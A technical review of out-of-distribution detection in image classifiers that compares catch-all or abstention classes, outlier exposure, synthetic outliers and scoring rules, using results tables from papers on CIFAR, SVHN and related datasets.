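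Abbasi and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 network on the usual 50,000 images, plus 15,000 CIFAR-100 images and 15,000 blends for the dustbin. They first removed vehicles, small and medium-sized mammals, and large carnivores from CIFAR-100 because these groups overlapped in meaning with CIFAR-10. This avoids contradictory labels, but it also removes pickup trucks and other hard cases from both the dustbin and the test. The CIFAR-100 network used the same mix, with outliers from 62 TinyImageNet classes that overlapped little with its own.

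### House numbers in both directions

The networks reject a picture when the dustbin class has the highest probability, so they need no threshold. The table gives the percentage of each unseen set that the networks rejected. An asterisk means the dustbin's training images came from the same set.

| Known classes | Dustbin images | SVHN | LSUN | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
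| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 and blends | 92.29 | 84.80 | 96.21* | 87.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 93.44 | 85.72 | 95.30* | 65.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 99.94* | 0 | 3.82 | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet and blends | 16.25 | 99.99 | – | 98.35* |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 23.61 | 100 | – | 97.37* |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 0 | 100* | – | 28.76 |

A CIFAR-10 network trained with SVHN house numbers in its dustbin class learned to reject house numbers and almost nothing else. It rejected none of the LSUN scenes. The same kind of network trained with CIFAR-100 images in the dustbin, such as orchids and skyscrapers, rejected more than nine in ten house numbers, although it had seen none in training.

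The CIFAR-100 network shows that this transfer is unreliable. It rejected nearly every LSUN scene but only 16.25% of the house numbers, and it assigned 67.75% of the house numbers to a known class with over 50% confidence. An ordinary CIFAR-100 network did so for 81.19%, so the dustbin class helped only modestly.

The mix of training images does not explain the failure. The dustbin label applied to 30,000 of the 80,000 images, or 37.5%, and each CIFAR-100 class to about 0.6%. A network that had learned only how common each label was would therefore reject every image. This network must have detected features of its known classes in most of the house numbers. CIFAR-100 has a clock class, for instance, and clock faces often have digits, but Abbasi and colleagues do not report which labels the house numbers received.

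The paper concludes that the dustbin network did better than OpenMax on both CIFAR datasets. OpenMax is an older method that estimates the probability of "none of these" from how far a picture's activations lie from the average for each class. On CIFAR-100, OpenMax rejected 62.40% of the house numbers, far more than the dustbin network, but it was also set to reject 10% of familiar images, while the dustbin network rejected only 5.02%.

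Adding the blends raised the CIFAR-10 network's rejection of TinyImageNet from 65.00% to 87.49%, but slightly lowered its rejection of SVHN and LSUN. A CIFAR-10 network with only blends in its dustbin rejected just 5.00% of CIFAR-100. This fits the two-moons example, where points along the boundary led the network to reject only a strip. Abbasi and colleagues give a single figure for each setting, so the smaller differences may be noise.

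### The cost on familiar images

An ordinary network classified 90.53% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly and 9.47% wrongly. A network with a dustbin class trained on CIFAR-100 outliers and blends classified 86.65% correctly and 4.61% wrongly, and rejected the other 8.74%. Across the 10,000 familiar images, it gave 388 fewer right answers and 486 fewer wrong ones than the ordinary network. Rejecting 874 of the ordinary network's answers at random would have removed only about 83 wrong ones.

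This trade will probably suit someone who can pass rejected pictures to a human, though it makes the catch-all probability a less clear sign that a picture belongs to no known class. An ambiguous picture of a cat or a dog should get a low catch-all probability, but the blends teach the network to put things that look half cat and half dog in the dustbin. Adding blends to the natural outliers raised the share of familiar images rejected from 5.69% to 8.74% on CIFAR-10, and from 0.93% to 5.02% on CIFAR-100.

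A dustbin set that barely affects performance on familiar images isn't necessarily a good choice either. The CIFAR-10 network trained with SVHN's house-number images in its dustbin class rejected just 0.07% of familiar images and kept an accuracy of 91.71%, but house numbers were the only unfamiliar images it could detect.

### How far the selection rule holds

In both comparisons the rule picked the better of two candidates. Even for the CIFAR-100 network, the recommended TinyImageNet outliers led to the rejection of 23.61% of house numbers, compared with none for LSUN. But 23.61% is still poor, and the developers could not have foreseen it from the histogram, because the rule compares outliers only with the known classes and not with the images the network will receive in use.

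A year later, Abbasi, Shui and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Metrics for Differentiating Out-of-Distribution Sets*, turned the rule into a number, the entropy of the class counts. A set that an ordinary network spreads evenly over ten classes scores ln 10, or 2.30, while one that it spreads evenly over only five scores 1.61. The researchers conceded that this measure was not enough on its own, because an evenly spread set can still cover only a small part of each class's region.

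They therefore added a coverage ratio. For each outlier, they find the four most similar familiar images, as measured in the network's last hidden layer. The ratio is the share of familiar images that appear in at least one of these groups of four. If the four closest images for all 10,000 outliers come from the same 1,000 of 10,000 familiar images, the ratio is only 10%. To separate sets of outliers that do equally well on the first two measures, they use the coverage distance, which is the average distance between the outliers and their four closest images.

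The measures need only one ordinary network, so they take much less computation than training a dustbin network on every candidate set. They also predicted large differences in how many outliers the networks rejected. CIFAR-10 networks rejected an average of 85.10% of outliers when trained with the recommended set, CIFAR-100, and 21.41% with the least recommended, SVHN. With SVHN as the known classes, the averages were 99.88% with CIFAR-100 outliers and 47.23% with iSUN, a collection of scenes. On a set of city sounds, the corresponding averages were 55.40% and 26.07%.

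CIFAR-100's success as a dustbin for CIFAR-10 might be due to visual resemblance rather than even coverage, since the two datasets come from the same source. The results with SVHN as the known set help separate these explanations, because CIFAR-100 also worked very well there despite not resembling house numbers. The cause could still be variety rather than even coverage, since CIFAR-100 contains many more kinds of thing than a collection of scenes does.

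The ranking of outlier sets is also less clear for networks trained with outlier exposure instead of a dustbin class. With CIFAR-10 as the known set, CIFAR-100 outliers gave the lowest average miss rate, 26.13%, but TinyImageNet outliers gave a higher AUROC, 93.89% compared with 93.03%.

The 2019 experiments do not include CIFAR-100 as the known set, so the case where the recommended outliers failed on SVHN remains unexplained. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports a similar gap. Outlier exposure improved a CIFAR-10 classifier's detection of most unseen sets but not of handwritten digits, probably because the digits differ so much from natural photographs. The rule is therefore a reasonable way to discard bad candidates, but an outlier set that passes it still needs testing on the kinds of image expected in use.

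### Counterfactual images

Outside images can be avoided altogether. Neal, Olson and colleagues (2018), in *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images*, started from familiar pictures and altered them just enough that they no longer seemed to belong to any known class. Their method uses an encoder, which compresses a picture x into a short list of numbers, and a generator, which turns such a list z back into a picture. Beginning with the list for a real picture, a program adjusts z to minimise

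‖z − E(x)‖² + ln(1 + Σ_i exp(C_i(G(z))))

Here E is the encoder, G is the generator, and C_i is the logit that an ordinary classifier gives to class i. The first term keeps the new picture close to the original. The second is the cross-entropy penalty for the label "none of these" when the catch-all logit is fixed at zero. Reducing this penalty pushes down the logits of all the known classes.

Neal and colleagues made 6,400 such pictures for each experiment, labelled them K+1, and trained a new classifier starting from the ordinary one's weights. They again fixed the catch-all logit at zero, so the classifier can raise the catch-all probability only by lowering its other logits. This makes the probabilities depend on the overall level of the logits, which an ordinary softmax ignores. In the cat-and-dog example, the house number with logits of 1 and −1 would get a catch-all probability of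 24.5%, and the real cat with logits of 6 and 4 would get 0.2%. Their final score is the catch-all probability minus the highest known-class probability.

In most of the tests, the unseen images came from classes held out from the same image set, so they were near OOD. The table gives AUROC in per cent, averaged over five random choices of classes.

| Known classes | Unseen classes | Maximum softmax | OpenMax | Counterfactual images |
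|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 from CIFAR-10 | The other 4 | 67.7 | 69.5 | 69.9 |
| 6 digits from SVHN | The other 4 | 88.6 | 89.4 | 91.0 |
| 4 from CIFAR-10, no animals | 10 animals from CIFAR-100 | 81.6 | 81.7 | 83.8 |
| 20 from TinyImageNet | The other 180 | 57.7 | 57.6 | 58.6 |

The improvements over the baseline are consistent but small, about 1 to 2.5 points. On CIFAR-10, the result varied by 3.8 points from one choice of classes to another, though presumably much of that is because some choices are harder for every method. Accuracy on the known classes did not fall, and on CIFAR-10 it rose from 80.1% to 82.1%.

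In the SVHN row, the classifier knows six digits and has to reject the other four, so the result doesn't test whether it can reject house numbers as foreign objects. The experiment shows that images similar to the known classes are hard to reject. On TinyImageNet, the detector scored only 8.6 points above guessing, even with a carefully designed set of outliers.

### Patched and corrupted images

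In *A Novel Data Augmentation Technique for Out-of-Distribution Sample Detection using Compounded Corruptions*, Hebbalaguppe, Ghosal and colleagues (2022) use a simpler method that needs no generator. They cut a rectangle from a picture of one class and paste it into the same place in a picture of another. They then corrupt the result with an effect such as noise, fog, blur or heavy JPEG compression, at one of five strengths. They train the network on one such image, labelled K+1, for every familiar image. At test time, they score each image by its catch-all probability and set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass.

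With CIFAR-100 as the known set, the detector caught 98.7% of SVHN images at a 5% false-alarm rate, against 20.9% for the maximum-softmax baseline. Abbasi and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network, which had real photographs in its dustbin, rejected only 16.25% of SVHN at almost the same false-alarm rate. The two studies used different network designs, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Accuracy fell from 77.8% to 76.8%, and training took about twice as long.

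Hebbalaguppe and colleagues also tested the two steps separately. Pasting alone caught 10.4% of SVHN and corruption alone caught 98.5%, so corruption accounts for nearly all the detection of house numbers. A further test on CIFAR-10 supports this. The detector caught 99.8% of three unseen sets, including SVHN, when the pasted rectangle could be any size, from almost nothing to almost the whole image. That figure fell to 84.1% when the rectangle had to cover between 10% and 90% of the image. The most valuable outliers seem to be corrupted pictures of a single familiar class, in which the rectangle hardly matters.

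The network therefore learns to put a blurred or noisy cat in the dustbin. Zhang and colleagues, who count blurry animals as familiar, would call that a mistake. The accuracy figures do not reflect this problem because they come from clean test images. Results on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, hint at its size. The CIFAR-10 detector flagged 78.5% of the dogs in PACS and 73.3% of the horses, although both are CIFAR-10 classes. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues count this as successful detection of a change in style, but a user who wanted those dogs recognised would see a false-alarm rate of 78.5%.

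It also suggests that on SVHN the network may be responding to image quality as well as unfamiliar content, because house numbers cropped from street photographs are often blurred or poorly lit. Several of the other test sets were the shrunken or cropped versions of LSUN and TinyImageNet. Zhang and colleagues excluded the shrunken versions because they contain resizing artifacts. There is little evidence on images that resemble a known class. The detector gave catch-all probabilities of 0.877, 0.997 and 0.983 to pictures of a cougar, a tiger and a lioness, which resemble the known class "cat".

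### Generated outliers in recent work

Later generators are more elaborate, but a better generator does not automatically make better outliers. *OpenGAN* (2021) points out that synthetic images may be too easy to tell from real ones, while a perfect generator would produce realistic pictures of the known classes, which are useless as outliers. *RODEO* (2025) says outliers should be diverse and similar to the familiar images, but still distinguishable from them in meaning.

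Two recent methods aim for that middle ground with diffusion models, the kind of generator behind most text-to-image tools. *BOOD* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) finds familiar images that a few small steps would push into another class. It moves the network's internal description of each image a little past the boundary between the classes, and the diffusion model turns the result into a picture. *Beyond Empirical Support* (Sun and Liu, 2026) instead searches for descriptions with few familiar images nearby, and discards candidates that have drifted too far from the meaning of the original class.

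With CIFAR-100 as the known set and a threshold that accepts 95% of known images, Liao and colleagues' method missed 5.42% of SVHN images and Sun and Liu's missed 5.38%. The baseline, which uses no outliers, missed 87.35%. An older method that makes outliers with a generative adversarial network (a generator and a critic trained against each other) did worse than the baseline, missing 89.45%. The choice of images therefore matters as much for synthetic outliers as it did for Abbasi and colleagues' photographs.

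Good results on SVHN also do not reliably carry over to other datasets. The two new methods missed 40.55% and 47.48% of the images in Places365, a collection of scenes. NPOS, an earlier method that samples from sparsely populated regions, missed only 11.14% of SVHN but 79.08% of Places365. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) criticizes many earlier studies for testing mainly on images unrelated to the training data. *GOOD* (2025), another diffusion method, acknowledges that the pre-trained generator limits how diverse the outliers can be.

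These figures measure how useful the images are for detection in general, not how well a catch-all class would work with them. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) gives some reason to doubt that it would work well. It found that putting all the outliers in a "garbage" class was almost never the best approach, though its garbage class gave each outlier less weight in training than the rival method did.

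More direct evidence comes from *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026), which adds an extra class to a system that locates objects in street photographs. A generator paints foreign objects into the training scenes, and the system learns to label them as out-of-distribution. Using a quarter of the painted objects gave most of the benefit with almost no loss of performance on the known classes. Using more of them improved detection further but lowered performance on the known classes somewhat. Painting fewer kinds of objects made the results worse. The generator also tends to alter cars and people near the painted object. Unless the developers restore those regions from the original photograph, the extra class fills up with slightly distorted examples of the known classes.

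## An abstention class against evenly spread probabilities

After choosing training outliers, developers have to decide what the network should output for them. They can use the catch-all label K+1, or keep only the known classes and train the network to spread its probability evenly over them, so that a cat-and-dog classifier labels a house number 50% cat and 50% dog. Papers from 2017 to 2021 disagree about which works better. Much of the disagreement comes from experiments that used different outliers. There is also a mathematical argument about what happens far from the training data.

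### One penalty under two names

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, proposed the even output under the name confidence loss. Their first author, Kimin Lee, also led the work on confident multiple choice learning, which pushes ensemble members towards even probabilities in much the same way. The network minimises

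L = E_familiar[−ln p_y(x)] + β · E_outliers[KL(U ‖ p(x))]

Here E is an average over the images named, p(x) is the network's output, y is the correct label and U is the even distribution, which gives each of the K classes 1/K. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows the more they differ. The number β sets the weight of the outliers.

Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks and colleagues published a year later, minimises

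L = E_familiar[−ln p_y(x)] + λ · E_outliers[−(1/K) Σ_k ln p_k(x)]

The confidence loss, KL(U ‖ p), equals the outlier exposure loss, −(1/K) Σ_k ln p_k, minus ln K, a constant that has no effect on training. For the house number classified as 88% cat and 12% dog, outlier exposure gives a penalty of 1.13 and the confidence loss gives 0.43. When the output is even, the penalties are 0.69 and 0. With an extra class, the outlier term would instead be −ln p_{K+1}(x).

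In practice, the two methods differed mainly in their outliers and tuning. Lee and colleagues' full method generates outliers near the edge of the familiar data, and they tuned β and other settings on 1,000 images from each OOD set. Hendrycks and colleagues used photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, and fixed λ at 0.5 for all image experiments. They trained an existing classifier for ten more epochs with these outliers. To catch 95% of SVHN images, the original CIFAR-10 classifier had to flag 28.8% of familiar images, and the retrained one 4.8%. For the CIFAR-100 classifier, the false alarm rate fell from 69.3% to 42.9%.

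These figures probably understate what outlier exposure can do. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with outliers from the start, its average false-alarm rate over all the unseen sets was 6.15%, compared with 9.50% for the retrained network. Its error on ordinary images was also lower, at 4.26% compared with 5.27%. They used retraining because it takes less time and sometimes less memory.

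In the cat-and-dog example, a perfectly trained network would give the same output, 50% for each class, to a house number and to a blurred pet that could be either animal. The problem is smaller with ten classes. Suppose a clear cat gets 99.91% for cat and 0.01% for each other class, a blurred pet gets 49.96% each for cat and dog and 0.01% for each of the other eight, and a house number gets 10% for every class. The highest probabilities are then 0.999, 0.500 and 0.100, so the blurred pet is closer to the house number than to the clear cat.

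Using the outlier penalty as the score helps here. It is 8.29 for the clear cat, 7.51 for the blurred pet and 2.30 for the house number, because it includes the eight classes to which the network gives almost no probability. Hendrycks and colleagues found that this score lowered the average false-alarm rate from 38.5% to 33.3% on CIFAR-100, but only from 9.5% to 9.0% on CIFAR-10.

They also tried a reject class with the same kind of outliers and wrote that it was "not as competitive" as evenly spread probabilities, but they gave no figures.

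### The overfitting objection

Lee and colleagues compare the confidence loss with an extra class in an appendix. The appendix text describes an SVHN classifier trained with CIFAR-10 outliers, but the table marks SVHN as the outlier set, and the 80.56% accuracy it lists for the confidence loss matches the paper's CIFAR-10 classifier. The results are therefore almost certainly for CIFAR-10 with SVHN outliers.

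The table below gives AUROC in per cent. The figures for ordinary training come from the paper's main text. ODIN, a detector by Liang and colleagues, softens the softmax probabilities and slightly alters each image before scoring it.

| OOD images | Ordinary training | Extra class | Confidence loss | Extra class with ODIN | Confidence loss with ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (used in training) | 46.6 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
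| TinyImageNet | 39.6 | 5.2 | 31.8 | 47.3 | 70.6 |
| LSUN | 40.7 | 5.6 | 34.8 | 48.3 | 73.1 |
| Random noise | 10.2 | 0.1 | 14.1 | 28.3 | 68.3 |

An AUROC of 5.2% is much worse than guessing. It means that the CIFAR-10 pictures usually got higher catch-all probabilities than the TinyImageNet pictures. No threshold on these probabilities would have made a useful detector, even if all of them were tiny. Lee and colleagues conclude that an extra class can overfit to the outliers it was trained on.

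That seems right for these outliers. Abbasi and colleagues had the same trouble when they trained a CIFAR-10 network's dustbin class on SVHN. But the confidence loss did badly too. With the simpler score, it was below 50% on every set it had not trained on, and worse than ordinary training on TinyImageNet and LSUN. The comparison therefore mostly shows that SVHN's house numbers are a poor choice of outlier.

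A plausible reason the extra class did worse is that it is scored by its catch-all probability, which a network can learn to raise for house numbers while learning nothing about other foreign images. The confidence loss is scored by the highest known-class probability, which carries some information even without training on outliers. In this experiment it carried unusually little. The ordinary network's AUROC on SVHN was 46.6%, compared with 91.8% for the one Hendrycks and colleagues started from. I would not draw a general conclusion about extra classes from such a weak network and a single, narrow set of outliers.

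### One region for everything unknown

Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, object to the extra class for a different reason. A network represents each image as a list of numbers, its feature vector F, just before computing the logits. An extra class requires the feature vectors of all unknown images to lie in one region, even if some of those images closely resemble a known class. Images of a pickup truck and a house number would have to share that region, although the pickup shares most of its features with trucks.

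The geometry bears this out. If w_k and b_k are the weights and the constant that produce the logit of class k, the catch-all class wins wherever

(w_{K+1} − w_k) · F + b_{K+1} − b_k > 0 for every known class k

Each of these conditions divides the feature space with a flat boundary, so the points that meet all of them form a single convex region. But that region can be large, and the earlier layers can map very different images into it.

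Dhamija and colleagues noticed that unknown images tend to have shorter feature vectors than known ones, and built a loss around this. Its first part, the entropic open-set loss, is the outlier exposure penalty with λ set to 1. The full version, the objectosphere loss, also controls the length of F:

- for a familiar image, it adds λ · max(ξ − ‖F‖, 0)²
- for a training outlier, it adds λ · ‖F‖²

Here λ is a separate weight and ξ is the minimum feature-vector length wanted for familiar images. With ξ at 50, a familiar image whose feature vector has length 30 adds 400λ, one with length 60 adds nothing, and an outlier with length 3 adds 9λ. If the last layer has no constants b_k, a feature vector of zero makes every logit zero and all the probabilities equal. Dhamija and colleagues prove that the combined outlier penalty is smallest only at this vector. An outlier can then share some features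 with a truck, as long as they are all weak. At test time, one can also multiply the class probability by ‖F‖, which Dhamija and colleagues call the scaled version.

They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, with half of the broad categories in CIFAR-100 as outliers, and tested them on SVHN and the other half. For every network, including the one with an extra class, they scored each image by its highest known-class probability. The table gives the percentage of familiar images that were accepted and correctly classified when the threshold let through 1% or 10% of the unseen images, so higher is better.

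| Training method | SVHN, 1% | SVHN, 10% | Unseen CIFAR-100, 1% | Unseen CIFAR-100, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.0 | 64.7 | 23.4 | 51.4 |
| Extra class | 48.0 | 69.8 | 34.3 | 60.5 |
| Even probabilities only | 42.8 | 62.1 | 35.0 | 58.6 |
| Objectosphere | 50.7 | 68.9 | 36.0 | 63.5 |
| Objectosphere, scaled | 54.5 | 70.1 | 43.3 | 66.5 |

The second and third rows test the dispute most directly, because they used the same networks and outliers. On SVHN, the extra class beat even probabilities at both thresholds and at two stricter ones. On the unseen half of CIFAR-100, the two were close. The scaled objectosphere loss was best throughout, so the length of the feature vector seems to matter more than whether the probabilities are even. That loss also has more settings to choose, λ and ξ.

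The objection looks much stronger in their other experiment, which used a classifier of handwritten digits with letters as outliers. When the threshold let through 1% of characters from the Devanagari script, the network with an extra class accepted and correctly classified 75.3% of the digits, compared with 95.8% for the network with even probabilities. But this network's feature vector had only two numbers, so that the researchers could plot the features, and eleven classes had to fit into two dimensions. ResNet-18's had 1,024, which leaves far more room for a separate region for the extra class.

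An extra class can also flag inputs with short feature vectors. If its weights are all zero, its logit is a constant, and the classifier picks the extra class whenever every known class has a lower logit, including for images that don't strongly activate any known class. Dhamija and colleagues trace this idea to a digit classifier from 1990. Neal and colleagues' classifier works the same way, with its catch-all logit fixed at zero.

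### Far from the training data

Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) make the main theoretical argument for an extra class in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection*. They argue that a network trained with the confidence loss can still be arbitrarily confident about inputs far from the familiar data, and they recommend a reject class instead.

The reason is the ReLU, a very common unit that passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of such units divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, worked out what this implies for distant inputs.

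Treat an image x as a list of numbers and multiply it by a growing factor β. The points βx lie along a ray. The regions are convex, so once the ray has left one it cannot come back, and since there are finitely many, it must eventually stay in the same region for good. From there on, the logit of class k is

z_k(βx) = β s_k + a_k

with a fixed slope s_k and a fixed constant a_k. The ratio between the probabilities of two classes is then

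p_j / p_i = exp(−β (s_i − s_j) + a_j − a_i)

If class i has the steeper slope, this ratio shrinks towards zero as β grows. The probability of the class with the steepest slope therefore approaches 1. Suppose the logits are 2β + 1 for cat and β + 5 for dog. At β = 1, dog has the higher logit (6 against 3), but at β = 10, cat does (21 against 15), and its probability is 99.8%.

The probabilities stay even only if all the slopes are exactly equal, in every direction. Training with outliers can bring the slopes close together, but β multiplies any difference that remains. Hein and colleagues' theorem holds for almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical linear parts in any region, which they consider a very weak condition.

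An extra class only needs the steepest slope, which is an easier condition to meet than the exact tie needed for evenly spread probabilities. If the catch-all logit in the example is 3β − 20, cat still wins at β = 10, but at β = 30 the catch-all class leads by 70 to 61 and gets more than 99.9% of the probability. If the logit is 1.5β − 20, it always stays below cat's, and the classifier labels distant inputs as cats with near certainty.

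By the same argument, the extra class fails in every direction where a known class has the steepest slope. Training doesn't rule this out, because the outliers affect the slopes mainly in the regions where they lie, and the ray may enter its final region far beyond them. A constant catch-all logit has a slope of zero, so it is the largest far along the ray only if all the known logits eventually fall. The objectosphere loss gives no guarantee either, because the feature vector usually grows along the ray too, so the scaled score makes the input look even more familiar.

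Hein and colleagues write that a reject option will not help to detect these inputs. This is true of a rule that rejects low-confidence answers, but for an extra class the theorem shows only that detection is not guaranteed. Vernekar and colleagues offer no guarantee for their reject class. In their two-dimensional tests, it did better than evenly spread probabilities when the outliers lay along the boundary of the familiar data, but neither was clearly better when the outliers were spread over the whole surrounding box.

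In *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2021) show the problem in another two-dimensional example. They drew outliers from a square around the data and trained a network with outlier exposure. The network's confidence was sensible near the data but too high far outside the square.

It is less clear how much this matters for photographs. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so a picture whose brightest value is 80% of the maximum can be multiplied by at most 1.25 before it stops being a valid image. For this reason, Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not directly apply to images. A house number from SVHN lies in the same bounded space as a CIFAR-10 picture, and the theorem does not determine which class will get the highest probability there. I think the theorem is best read as a warning that a classifier that behaves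 well around the outliers may not behave well beyond them.

Someone who needs a guarantee has to change the classifier. Cho and Choo (2022), in *Towards Accurate Open-Set Recognition via Background-Class Regularization*, point out that a threshold on softmax probabilities accepts infinitely wide regions of feature space, even after training with outlier exposure or the objectosphere loss. They instead give each class an anchor point and reject an image whose features are too far from every anchor. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) adds estimates of the density of familiar and foreign images in input space, and uses them to guarantee low confidence far from the training data.

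### 100,000 unlabelled photographs

In *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift*, Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues (2021) aimed to show that the objections to an extra class do not hold in practice. They trained an extra class in the usual way, with 100,000 unlabelled pictures from Tiny Images as outliers. They call the extra output an abstention class and use its probability as the score. Their loss, unlike that of outlier exposure, has no weight λ to tune.

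They concede that, in theory, the abstention class might capture only images whose features align with its weights, which is close to Dhamija and colleagues' objection. They respond with experiments. The table gives FPR95, here the percentage of familiar images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD images. Both methods used the same network design. The numbers after ± are standard deviations over five training runs.

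| OOD images | CIFAR-10, outlier exposure | CIFAR-10, abstention class | CIFAR-100, outlier exposure | CIFAR-100, abstention class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 4.8 | 2.0 ± 0.69 | 42.9 | 40.46 ± 11.96 |
| LSUN | 12.1 | 0.1 ± 0.06 | 57.5 | 9.27 ± 4.62 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 17.3 | 0.22 ± 0.12 | 49.8 | 23.37 ± 5.30 |
| Random noise | 0.7 | 0.13 ± 0.14 | 12.1 | 13.26 ± 14.74 |

For CIFAR-10, the abstention class did very well, and varied outliers clearly avoided the collapse that Lee and colleagues saw. For CIFAR-100, the improvement is also large on scenes, but not on SVHN. There, the five runs had a standard deviation of 11.96, so their average has a standard error of about 5.3 points, more than twice the gap between the two methods. The abstention class had a slightly lower AUROC, at 85.44% against 86.9%. Thulasidasan and colleagues treat results within one standard deviation as equivalent,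 which is reasonable here.

A false-alarm rate of 40% is poor in any case, because a user who wanted to catch 95% of house numbers would get warnings on two in five ordinary pictures. A second network design, ResNet-34, had a rate of 41.31%, so the weakness is not limited to one architecture. Abbasi and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network also did far worse on house numbers than on LSUN scenes.

The comparison with outlier exposure is also less direct than it looks in the table. Thulasidasan and colleagues took the outlier exposure figures from the original paper, and those figures came from the shorter retraining procedure and the simpler score. Training with outliers from the start would probably have narrowed the gap on CIFAR-10, and the better score might have narrowed it on CIFAR-100. The outliers also differed. Hendrycks and colleagues removed every CIFAR picture from Tiny Images, while Thulasidasan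 and colleagues describe their sample as uncurated and mostly disjoint from the known classes, so some of the pictures labelled K+1 may show cats or trucks.

In their tests on text, the abstention class did not always do better than outlier exposure. Film-review classifiers were trained with Wikipedia sentences as outliers. On a different collection of film reviews, the false-alarm rate was 0.7% with the abstention class and 32.6% with outlier exposure. On descriptions of photographs, the rates were 70.9% and 33.0%. An extra class can learn its training outliers too narrowly, even when there are many of them.

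The image experiments are now difficult to repeat exactly. The creators of Tiny Images withdrew the dataset over racist and otherwise offensive labels and pornographic pictures, and asked researchers to delete their copies, according to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*. Fox News' *MIT pulls massive AI dataset over racist, misogynistic content* (2020) dates their letter to the end of June 2020, after the outlier exposure work but before the abstention paper.

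Kristiadi and colleagues compared the two kinds of target more evenly by building both into the same Bayesian networks, which average their predictions over many plausible settings of the weights. The extra class was easy to add because K+1 is just another label. For outlier exposure, they had to enter each outlier K times, once under every known class, so one copy of a house-number image is labeled "cat" and another "dog". They also tested two other methods that use even probabilities as targets, and describe the extra class as the simple and best-performing choice. A later proof that the objectives are closely related makes it less surprising that their ranking depends so much on the outliers and the score.

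## One network with a background class, scored in three ways

In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) derived three warning scores from a network with a catch-all class, which they call a background class. One is the score that outlier exposure uses implicitly. The researchers computed all three from the same trained networks, which separates the effect of the score from the effect of the training.

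### What an ideal classifier would output

Cross-entropy is lowest when a network's outputs match the true frequencies of the labels. For a picture x, let p(in|x) be the probability that it came from the familiar images and not from the outliers in the training mix. An ideal classifier gives the catch-all class the remainder, 1 − p(in|x). It divides p(in|x) among the known classes according to p(k|x, in), the probability of class k if the picture is familiar:

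output for known class k = p(in|x) · p(k|x, in)

output for the catch-all class = 1 − p(in|x)

Two scores follow directly. The first is one minus the catch-all probability, and the second is the highest output among the known classes. If m is the largest of the p(k|x, in), they are

s1 = p(in|x)

s2 = p(in|x) · m

The third score comes from outlier exposure, where the target for an outlier is 1/K for every class. If f_k is the network's output for class k, the expected penalty at x is

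−Σ_k [p(in|x) · p(k|x, in) + (1 − p(in|x))/K] · ln f_k

This is ordinary cross-entropy with the bracket as the target, so the ideal output for class k equals the bracket. Outlier exposure usually scores a picture by its highest output, which is

s3 = p(in|x) · m + (1 − p(in|x))/K

A network with a catch-all class can also produce s3, by adding 1/K of the catch-all probability to the highest known-class probability. All three scores are higher for more familiar pictures, so a detector flags pictures with low scores.

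Suppose we give a CIFAR-10 classifier a blurred photo of a cat and a photo of a pickup truck. The cat probably belongs to one of the ten classes but is hard to classify. The pickup probably belongs to none of them, but if it did belong to one, that class would almost certainly be "truck".

| Picture | Probability of being familiar | Top class if familiar | s1 | s2 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
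| Blurred cat | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Pickup truck | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.27 |

All three scores are higher for the cat, by 0.70 under s1, 0.17 under s2 and 0.10 under s3. If the pickup's p(in|x) were 0.35, s2 would still rank the cat higher (0.36 against 0.33), but s3 would incorrectly rank the pickup higher (0.40 against 0.37). At 0.4, s2 would also rank the pickup higher. Only s1 does not depend on how sure the classifier is about the class, and s3 gives this the most weight. With 100 classes, 1/K is 0.01, so s2 and s3 are nearly equal.

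Bitterwolf and colleagues give an example in which s3 fails completely. A classifier has to name the country that issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin has a national design, and the other is the same in every country. The training outliers are poker chips. For the common side, p(in|x) is 1 and every country has a probability of 1/K, so s3 is 1/K. For a poker chip, p(in|x) is 0 and s3 is again 1/K. More training does not help, because outlier exposure trains the classifier to give the same output in both cases. With 20 countries, s2 would be 0.05 for the coin and 0 for the chip, a small gap but enough to rank them, while s1 would be 1 for the coin and 0 for the chip.

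### The link to a two-way classifier

The simplest detector is a binary discriminator, a network with one output trained to tell familiar images from outliers without learning the classes. Its ideal output is also p(in|x), so an ideal catch-all class scored by s1 detects outliers exactly as well as this network does.

The result extends to scores that look different. Bitterwolf and colleagues call two scores equivalent if they put every pair of pictures in the same order, since they then have the same AUROC and FPR95 on any test. Let r be the density of familiar images around x divided by the density of outliers there, and λ the weight of the outliers in training relative to the familiar images. Then

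p(in|x) = r / (r + λ)

This always increases with r. For example, pictures with r of 4 and 1 get 0.8 and 0.5 when λ is 1, and 0.5 and 0.2 when λ is 4. The share of outliers in the training mix therefore doesn't affect the ideal ranking by s1.

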